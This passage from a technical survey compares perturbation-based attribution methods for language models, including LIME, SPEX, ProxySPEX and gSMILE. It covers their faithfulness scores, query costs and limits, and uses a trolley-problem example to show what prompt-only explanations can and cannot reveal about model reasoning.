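LIME's low score comes from its additive form. Each method had more than 16,000 samples, and a linear model that weighted all samples equally, without LIME's proximity weight, also scored 0.38. The result is weak evidence about SPEX's efficiency, because a context of 13 sentences has only 8,192 presence vectors, and testing them all would have taken fewer queries than SPEX used. For contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, where exhaustive testing is impossible, the gap was smaller, with SPEX scoring 0.63 and LIME 0.53.

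Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used HotpotQA, but considered linear surrogates often faithful. Their measure may explain part of the difference, because it checked whether the surrogate ranked removals correctly, which a surrogate can do even if its predicted values are wrong. They also deleted sentences, while Kang and colleagues replaced them with a symbol for an unknown word, and the two teams explained different models.

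SPEX also recovered the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answers. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), this is a weak test of interactions because the annotators marked a set of words without recording how the words combine.

The main practical obstacle is the number of model queries. SPEX needs about 20,000 for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large set of parts interacts strongly in these models, its smaller subsets usually do too. It fits boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and extracts the interactions from them. As samples were added, Lasso's fit levelled off while ProxySPEX's continued to improve. However, ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to reproduce the behaviour of the trees, far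 more than the handful of words that LIME shows a reader.

### SMILE for generative models

SMILE is a variant of LIME that uses statistical distances between distributions. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a thesis posted in 2026, extends it to language models and to models that edit images from written instructions. The extended method, gSMILE, removes words from the prompt and has the model produce a new output each time. The regression predicts the Wasserstein distance between each new output and the original. For text, this is the least total movement needed to turn the word embeddings of one output into those of the other. gSMILE keeps LIME's proximity weight but bases it on the same kind of distance between the original and altered prompts.

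The table shows Dehghani's results for older GPT, LLaMA and Claude models. The first two columns are averages over ten prompts, and the last two come from the single prompt "What is the meaning of life?"

| Model | Agreement with chosen keywords (AUROC) | Stability (Jaccard) | R², 32 samples | R², 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
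| Claude | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The first column measures how well the coefficients separate the words a person considered important from the rest (0.5 is chance), so it doesn't test faithfulness. For the stability test, Dehghani added a meaningless symbol to the end of each prompt, which changed many of the highlighted words.

The fall in R² suggests that the score at 32 samples was inflated, because the surrogate had seven coefficients and few outputs to match. The prompt has six words, so there are only 64 possible presence vectors, and a run of 256 samples must repeat some of them. If the model words its answer differently each time a vector repeats, no surrogate based on the presence vector can predict the difference.

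Dehghani also reports a higher R² with the Wasserstein distance (0.71) than with cosine distance (0.32). But changing the distance changes the numbers the surrogate predicts, so the higher R² doesn't show that the explanations are more faithful. gSMILE took 5% to 9% longer than LIME with 60 samples.

### Dependence on the prompt and internal reasoning

These methods can show that an output depends on parts of the prompt, and querying the model directly can often confirm it. Kang and colleagues gave two models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The prompt also states that pulling it may cause some physical strain. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the sentence about strain a negative effect on the correct answer, although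 the sentence is another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

The regression can't establish how the model arrived at its answer, because two models that respond identically to every perturbed prompt get identical coefficients, even if their internal computations have nothing in common. For example, GPT-4o mini got the same puzzle wrong 92.1% of the time, and SPEX found a harmful interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely. That is plausible, but the same interaction could appear if the model had overlooked the word "away".

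Butler and colleagues accordingly separate which inputs matter from how the model computes with them, and leave the second question to research on the internals of networks. Dehghani goes further and says that gSMILE's word highlights on exam questions reveal the model's internal reasoning, but a method that sees only prompts and outputs can't do that.

This limit also applies to models that write out their thoughts before answering. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used AT2 to trace answers back to sentences in those thoughts. A high score predicts that removing the sentence would make the answer less likely, but the sentence may still inaccurately describe the computation that produced the answer.
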